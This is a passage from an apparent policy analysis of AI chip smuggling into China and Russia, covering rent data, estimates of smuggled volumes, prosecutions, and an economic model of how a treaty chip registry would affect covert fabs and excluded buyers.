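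Other indexes show a similar fall, though their rent levels differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 (a version that Nvidia pairs with its own processor) fell by 10 percent in November, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most contracts, it was the first monthly fall on record. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a much higher B300 rent of $10.85 per hour, after a 5.7 percent drop in the last full week of November.

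B300 rents in China rose nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December, as customers who could no longer rent abroad looked for chips at home.

A single rule can lower the value of chips abroad and raise it in China, as the November rule did for B300s held by lawful owners abroad and those in Chinese data centers. Before November, a data center in Malaysia could rent to Tencent or to an American start-up, so Chinese demand helped hold up rents outside China. The rule separated the two groups of customers, so chips in Malaysia had to compete for non-Chinese customers, while Chinese companies had to share the chips already in China.

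### How much of this did the rule cause?

The rule can't explain most of the rise in Chinese server prices. If the price rose from $570,000 to $3 million in a year, over 90 percent of that rise had happened by November 9. Even if the price reached $3.4 million, Ferreira's top figure, almost 80 percent of the rise had happened by then.

The earlier rise had several causes:

- **Arrests and investigations.** These reduced the supply of smuggled servers, and the timing fits, since prices jumped after the charges in March.
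- **Chinese customs policy.** Washington approved exports of the H200, an older chip, but Chinese customs officers had orders to block it. The first shipments of Nvidia chips came only around September and were small and tightly controlled, according to Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*. Companies that might have bought H200s had to look for smuggled B300s instead.
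- **Chinese demand.** Use of AI models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and the following February and March.
- **Memory prices.** 衡宇 (2026), in *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元*, reports that some of Nvidia's largest customers should expect to pay over 15 percent more for servers delivered from early 2027, mostly because of memory.

Memory costs and worldwide demand for AI affect American buyers too, so the US price shows roughly how much they contributed to the Chinese increase. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the US price rose by 10 percent and the Chinese price by 75 percent, so these two factors account for only a small part of the Chinese increase. The comparison can't separate the effects of the arrests, customs policy and growing demand in China, since none of these affected American buyers much.

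The United States had barred the B300 from China from the start, so the chip's legal status did not change as the price rose. Most of the rise therefore looks like the usual result of enforcement against sellers, as in the drug trade.

The fall in rents abroad is a better test of the November rule, but it had other causes too. Jain said rents were already falling in October, before the rule. SemiAnalysis names three sources of new supply: about 300 megawatts of existing capacity that the rule left without tenants, more than 600 megawatts from an Nvidia program with several cloud companies, and up to 3 gigawatts that SpaceX is building.

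At two kilowatts per chip, 300 megawatts would run about 150,000 chips, or 0.75 percent of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips. If the demand for computing power had an elasticity of −0.5, that many extra chips would lower rents by about 1.5 percent. But cloud companies and AI laboratories had committed almost all new capacity to contracts of up to five years, so few chips were available for shorter periods, and 150,000 more could lower short-term rents by much more.

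Demand for AI chips in general was not falling. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that B200 rents in November were 28 percent higher than in May. In the week when EconoTimes recorded a 5.7 percent drop for the B300, it recorded a 4.7 percent rise for the B200 and gains for the H100 and H200. The supply of B300s in particular had increased, which could be explained by the resale of B300s meant for Chinese customers or by new supply from Nvidia's program. Elon Musk said that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips had become cheaper and that rents for large clusters with fast networks were still rising, though he has an interest in saying so because SpaceX is about to start renting out chips itself.

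Rents rose in China while they fell elsewhere, which is the best evidence that the rule affected them. More supply from Nvidia or SpaceX could explain the fall abroad but not the rise in China. Nvidia's reported halt to shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, probably a response to the same rule, may have contributed by closing off smuggling routes. But the data cover only a few weeks, and the rule's grace period for existing Chinese customers has not ended.

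### Lawful chips and undeclared chips

The B300s on offer in November were genuine, and Nvidia had sold them lawfully. Their owners lost the customers they had planned for, but American companies could still legally buy or rent the chips. Because chips were so scarce, switching to other renters reduced the owners' rent by only about 7 percent. Owners of an undeclared chip couldn't turn to other lawful buyers in the same way, because every such buyer would face the same penalty for using it. Its price among lawful buyers should therefore fall by much more than 7 percent, as long as inspectors have a fair chance of finding it.

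If Chinese buyers were paying $3 million for a server that sold for $550,000 in the United States, an owner who sold to an American instead gave up $2.45 million, or about $306,000 per chip. Owners who did this deliberately must have expected the penalties, lost supply and trouble from smuggling to outweigh that gain. That would be a remarkably strong deterrent for a chip worth perhaps $70,000. Besides governments, owners had to worry about sellers of Nvidia chips, who were refusing to supply anyone who rented to Chinese companies, and banks in the region, which were asking borrowers who was using their chips.

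There are less encouraging explanations. Perhaps few Chinese buyers would pay $3 million, and several hundred servers arriving at once would have lowered the price. Owners who did sell to smugglers would also have kept quiet, so CNBC would have heard only from law-abiding owners.

Many large Chinese technology companies avoid owning restricted Nvidia hardware because they worry about US sanctions, according to Reuters. They can still rent the chips from a smaller company that has less to lose. The threat of sanctions thus changes who owns the chips more than who uses them. A disposable company would shield its customers from a registry's penalties in much the same way.

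The Chinese prices matter for a registry because they show that an excluded buyer's bid can be far above the licensed price. If a licensed chip sold for $40,000 and an excluded buyer would pay five times as much, an undeclared chip could sell for $200,000 instead of the $13,000 that a lawful buyer would offer. Smugglers and brokers would take a share, perhaps most of it. Those who supply China today buy servers lawfully in other countries at close to the normal price, so they get the markup rather than Nvidia or TSMC. A covert fab could bargain for more of it, since it would be selling to the same brokers and would know what the chips fetch.

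High prices also encourage excluded buyers to look for substitutes. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese-made chips. President Trump has suggested that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, to China in two or three years. A buyer who expects to have good Chinese chips or legal Blackwells soon should pay less for a smuggled server now. A global production cap would also limit Huawei's output, so buyers excluded by the registry would have fewer alternatives than Chinese companies have today.

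## How many undeclared chips could still be sold to sanctioned or rogue buyers?

Smugglers probably brought about 280,000 AI chips into China in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If China stayed outside the agreement, its companies could buy all 100,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example in less than five months at that rate. Penalties in other countries would not lower the price they paid. If China joined, the remaining demand would probably be far smaller. The best-documented sale to Russia, for example, involved about 8,000 chips.

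### Who the excluded buyers are

Of the possible buyers, a large state outside the agreement has the most money and the most uses for chips. Its companies want them for ordinary business as well as military work, and can install them openly because inspectors aren't allowed in. China would be such a state if it refused to join. An agreement without the United States would make little sense, since most new AI computing power has ended up there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of computing power added since 2022 at about 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent.

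A member state that secretly cheats also has a large budget, but it has to hide the chips from inspectors on its own territory. It would want them for a particular project, such as training a military system larger than the agreement allows, and might pay almost any price. But foreign brokers could expose it, so it would probably rather make the chips in one of its own fabs.

Smaller sanctioned states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea have less money and fewer uses for the chips. At $60,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $600 million, which Russia could afford much more easily than North Korea.

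Most private companies can buy licensed chips. The excluded ones are those that are blacklisted or want to train a forbidden model. An AI company planning such a model might pay well over $40,000 for a chip that inspectors don't know about, but it would have to hide thousands. Criminals who use AI for fraud or hacking need far fewer. A gang with $10 million could buy about 170 chips at $60,000 each, but would probably find it easier to rent computing time under a false name.

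### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large numbers of chips from server makers, and send some of them on to China.

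CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can list servers they have not yet found.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, discounted allegations that might be false, and scaled up the result to allow for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that about a quarter of diversion is detected. It then estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000. Its combined estimate was 660,000, with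 a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Estimates of smuggling depend most on the guess about how many diverted chips investigators find. If they find 10 percent rather than 80 percent, the same set of cases implies eight times as much smuggling.

Epoch AI also compared its count of physical chips with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
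|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for the two years, close to Epoch AI's. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

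Customs records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have less reason to deceive Chinese customs, since selling export-controlled chips is legal in China. At the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, because two countries can record the same goods differently when they pass through a third. But a gap that large on one route makes the low end of the CNAS range hard to believe.

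### Prosecutions and investigations

| Case | Alleged quantity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 chips ($2.5 billion) | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at first | US investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | About 10,000 chips | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
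| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |
| Taiwanese indictment | 74 servers, or about 590 chips | Nine people charged |

The Super Micro figure covers servers sold to a front company, and fewer may have reached China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places $510 million worth there in April and May 2025, though a policy brief by FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, gives $150 million for those months. Prosecutors believe most of the rest also went to China, because the buyer had no room for so many servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, names the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

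EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that smugglers had already sent the real equipment to China and left replicas behind. At eight chips per server, 2,107 servers would hold almost 17,000 chips. A broker in the case pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to testify.

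Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia looked for them in late 2025 and found about 86,000. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips at other warehouses, but has not said how many it found there. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found large imports after that. A registry that recorded each chip's site could have settled much of this dispute in a few days.

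Other cases are smaller. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, and the people they charged reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (2026)). US authorities arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). In October 2026, Malaysia said it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)).

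C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined small purchases. In government records covering about six months, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, so not every excluded buyer pays the huge markups seen on B300 servers.

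### Sales to Russia, and the chips on China Telecom's network

Between April and August 2024, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai sold Russian companies more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s, according to a Bloomberg analysis of trade data cited in Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*. AI Frontiers, apparently describing the same trade, reports more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or about $37,500 per chip, which was near the top of the normal price range at the time.

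Chinese resellers now advertise newer chips to Russian customers. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes one company in Foshan that offered 80 servers with B300s in October 2026. The company said the servers were in Malaysia and would be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. These offers are not confirmed sales, but trade records show the company has sent some semiconductors and servers to Russia. Three days after BIS announced its new rule in November, the company warned customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no longer guaranteed legal re-export.

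There is much less public evidence of AI chip sales to Iran or North Korea than to China or Russia. The trade may be small, or investigators may have looked harder at China and Russia.

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Liu first reported the finding in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. Lava could not tell where the chips were, and a network address alone does not prove that China Telecom owns them. Thirty-two chips would fit in four servers, so the case matters more as evidence of how outsiders might find such chips, though a state that wanted to hide a cluster would keep its monitoring systems off public networks.

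### Small for Nvidia, large for the buyers

Nvidia responded to the China Telecom report by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket," according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is nearly right on a world scale, since Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But it was also about a third of China's, and about as much as the American AI company xAI had.

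Tavenner equates 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. If those chips had the computing power that Epoch AI estimates, one such supercomputer had between 330,000 and 660,000 H100-equivalents. If the 100,000 undeclared chips in the example were B200s, they would provide about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or about 35 to 70 percent of one such supercomputer.

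The Russian purchase was only 1 to 2 percent of one, but it looks large next to the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under those limits, 16 H100s would need two years to complete a forbidden training run. Eight thousand H100s could do it in about a day and a half if they worked together efficiently. A trade too small to affect Nvidia's sales could therefore defeat the purpose of an agreement.

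### What excluded buyers do to the fab's gain

In the earlier example, a fab made 100,000 undeclared chips for $8,000 each, and lawful buyers would pay $40,000 without a registry or $13,000 with one. Now suppose that 30,000 of the chips go to excluded buyers at $60,000 each. Without a registry, the fab gains

30,000 × ($60,000 − $8,000) + 70,000 × ($40,000 − $8,000) = $3.8 billion

With a registry, only the second part shrinks:

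30,000 × ($60,000 − $8,000) + 70,000 × ($13,000 − $8,000) = $1.91 billion

| Chips that excluded buyers take | Gain without a registry | Gain with a registry | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 billion | $0.5 billion | 84 percent |
| 30,000 | $3.8 billion | $1.91 billion | 50 percent |
| 100,000 | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion | None |

The registry directly lowers the price only of undeclared chips that are not sold to excluded buyers. Even if inspectors were so good that lawful buyers would pay no more than the production cost for an undeclared chip, the fab would gain $1.56 billion by selling 30,000 to excluded buyers. At a 30 percent chance of detection, deterring the fab would take a penalty of $5.2 billion.

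### What limits excluded demand

At two kilowatts per chip, 100,000 B200s need about 200 megawatts. China could supply that easily. Satellites can usually spot data centers above 10 megawatts, so a member state that cheated would need to spread the chips across at least 20 smaller sites or camouflage them very well. Iran and North Korea are both short of electricity. Many older buildings also can't remove as much heat as the latest servers produce.

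Chips split among small sites would be hard to use for a large training run, but they could still run trained models, which may be all a criminal group or an army needs. A buyer who wanted to train large models would also have to obtain fast switches and cables secretly.

Skilled engineers are scarce outside the leading AI countries. WireScreen notes that Russia is not developing frontier AI models and uses advanced chips mainly to support its defense industry. A country like that might want thousands of chips, but would struggle to use hundreds of thousands well. It would also have to maintain them without support from the chip designer, though independent workshops can do many repairs.

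Middlemen take part of what the buyer pays. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the original price, and lists one broker who sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. If a broker doubles the price, the final buyer has to pay $120,000 for the fab to get $60,000. Brokers are also easier to catch than states, and every arrest raises the price the remaining brokers charge.

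Buyers also worry about fakes. Prosecutors in Houston allege that people at a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods "SANDKYAN," a brand that does not exist. A buyer who received such a box would have to install the chips to find out what they are, perhaps after paying. Excluded buyers cannot look up a chip's origin in the registry, although they can test its speed. The fear of fakes should lower bids from first-time buyers more than bids from those with a trusted supplier.

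Domestic chips would reduce China's demand only a little for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for tighter controls, cites an estimate that Chinese companies would buy 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20 chips a year. The H20 is much weaker than a B200, but a market of that size could still easily absorb 100,000 undeclared chips.

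These limits would restrain Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminals much more than China, which has the electricity, the engineers and an established network of dealers.

### Why membership matters more than the registry's design

China is an excluded buyer now, but the draft treaty would make it a founding member alongside the United States. Chinese companies could then buy licensed chips, and would lose that supply if inspectors caught them with undeclared ones. Dealers who now sell restricted chips openly in Shenzhen would be breaking Chinese law.

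If China joined and the remaining excluded buyers took 20,000 chips a year, the fab in the example would gain $1.44 billion with a registry, compared with $5.2 billion if China stayed out and bought everything. The 20,000 figure is generous, since it assumes that Russia kept buying at its 2024 pace and leaves about 4,000 chips for everyone else. Better inspections that raised the chance of catching a lawful buyer from 20 to 25 percent would cut the fab's gain by another $400 million if China were a member, but would not reduce it if China stayed out.

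Some evidence suggests that legal access reduces smuggling. The United States stopped exports of the H20 to China in April 2025, and over the next three months smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China. When the United States lifted the ban in July, demand on the gray market appeared to fall. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the gray market recovered.

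China's joining would not be enough to curb undeclared sales if its share of the licensed chips were too small, because waits and rationing lead even lawful buyers to bid more for undeclared chips. Beijing would also have to punish Chinese companies that bought them, including state-owned ones, and might itself decide to cheat. Joining would at least give inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centers.

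If China stayed outside the agreement, it would also be easier to supply smaller states. Resellers in Foshan and Hong Kong already offer restricted servers to Russia, and they could offer undeclared chips the same way without breaking any rule at home.

### Would a registry send covert chips to the most dangerous users?

If lawful companies stop buying undeclared chips, a fab that cheats anyway has to sell more of them to sanctioned or rogue buyers. A chip that might have gone to an ordinary cloud company could then go to a weapons laboratory.

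To see how large this effect might be in the example, suppose excluded buyers would buy no chips at $80,000 and 1,500 more for every $1,000 off the price, so they buy 30,000 at $60,000. Without a registry, the fab has no reason to charge them less than $60,000, because it would earn less on every chip it sold them and lawful buyers will pay $40,000 for the rest. Once the registry has cut the lawful price to $13,000, the fab earns most by lowering the excluded price to about $46,500 and selling those buyers about 50,000 chips. Its gain is then about $2.2 billion instead of $1.91 billion, and some 20,000 more chips go to buyers whom nobody inspects.

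Supporters of a registry can reply that the fab would make fewer chips, or none. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it falls from $12.7 billion without a registry to $7.3 billion with one, even after the fab shifts sales toward excluded buyers. If governments can credibly threaten $10 billion, the registry deters the fab from making any of the 100,000 chips, including the 30,000 that excluded buyers would have received without it. If they can threaten only $5 billion, the fab still cheats, and more of its chips reach excluded buyers than would without a registry. It would probably make fewer chips in total, though, since a profit of $5,000 on each sale to a lawful buyer may not be worth the extra risk.

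Governments could reduce the danger by punishing a fab more heavily for sales to excluded buyers than for other undeclared sales, and by paying informers. CNAS recommends rewards for reporting export violations, modeled on a US program for financial crimes that pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. Ten percent of a $5 billion penalty would be $500 million, probably more than any broker or shipping agent could earn by keeping quiet.
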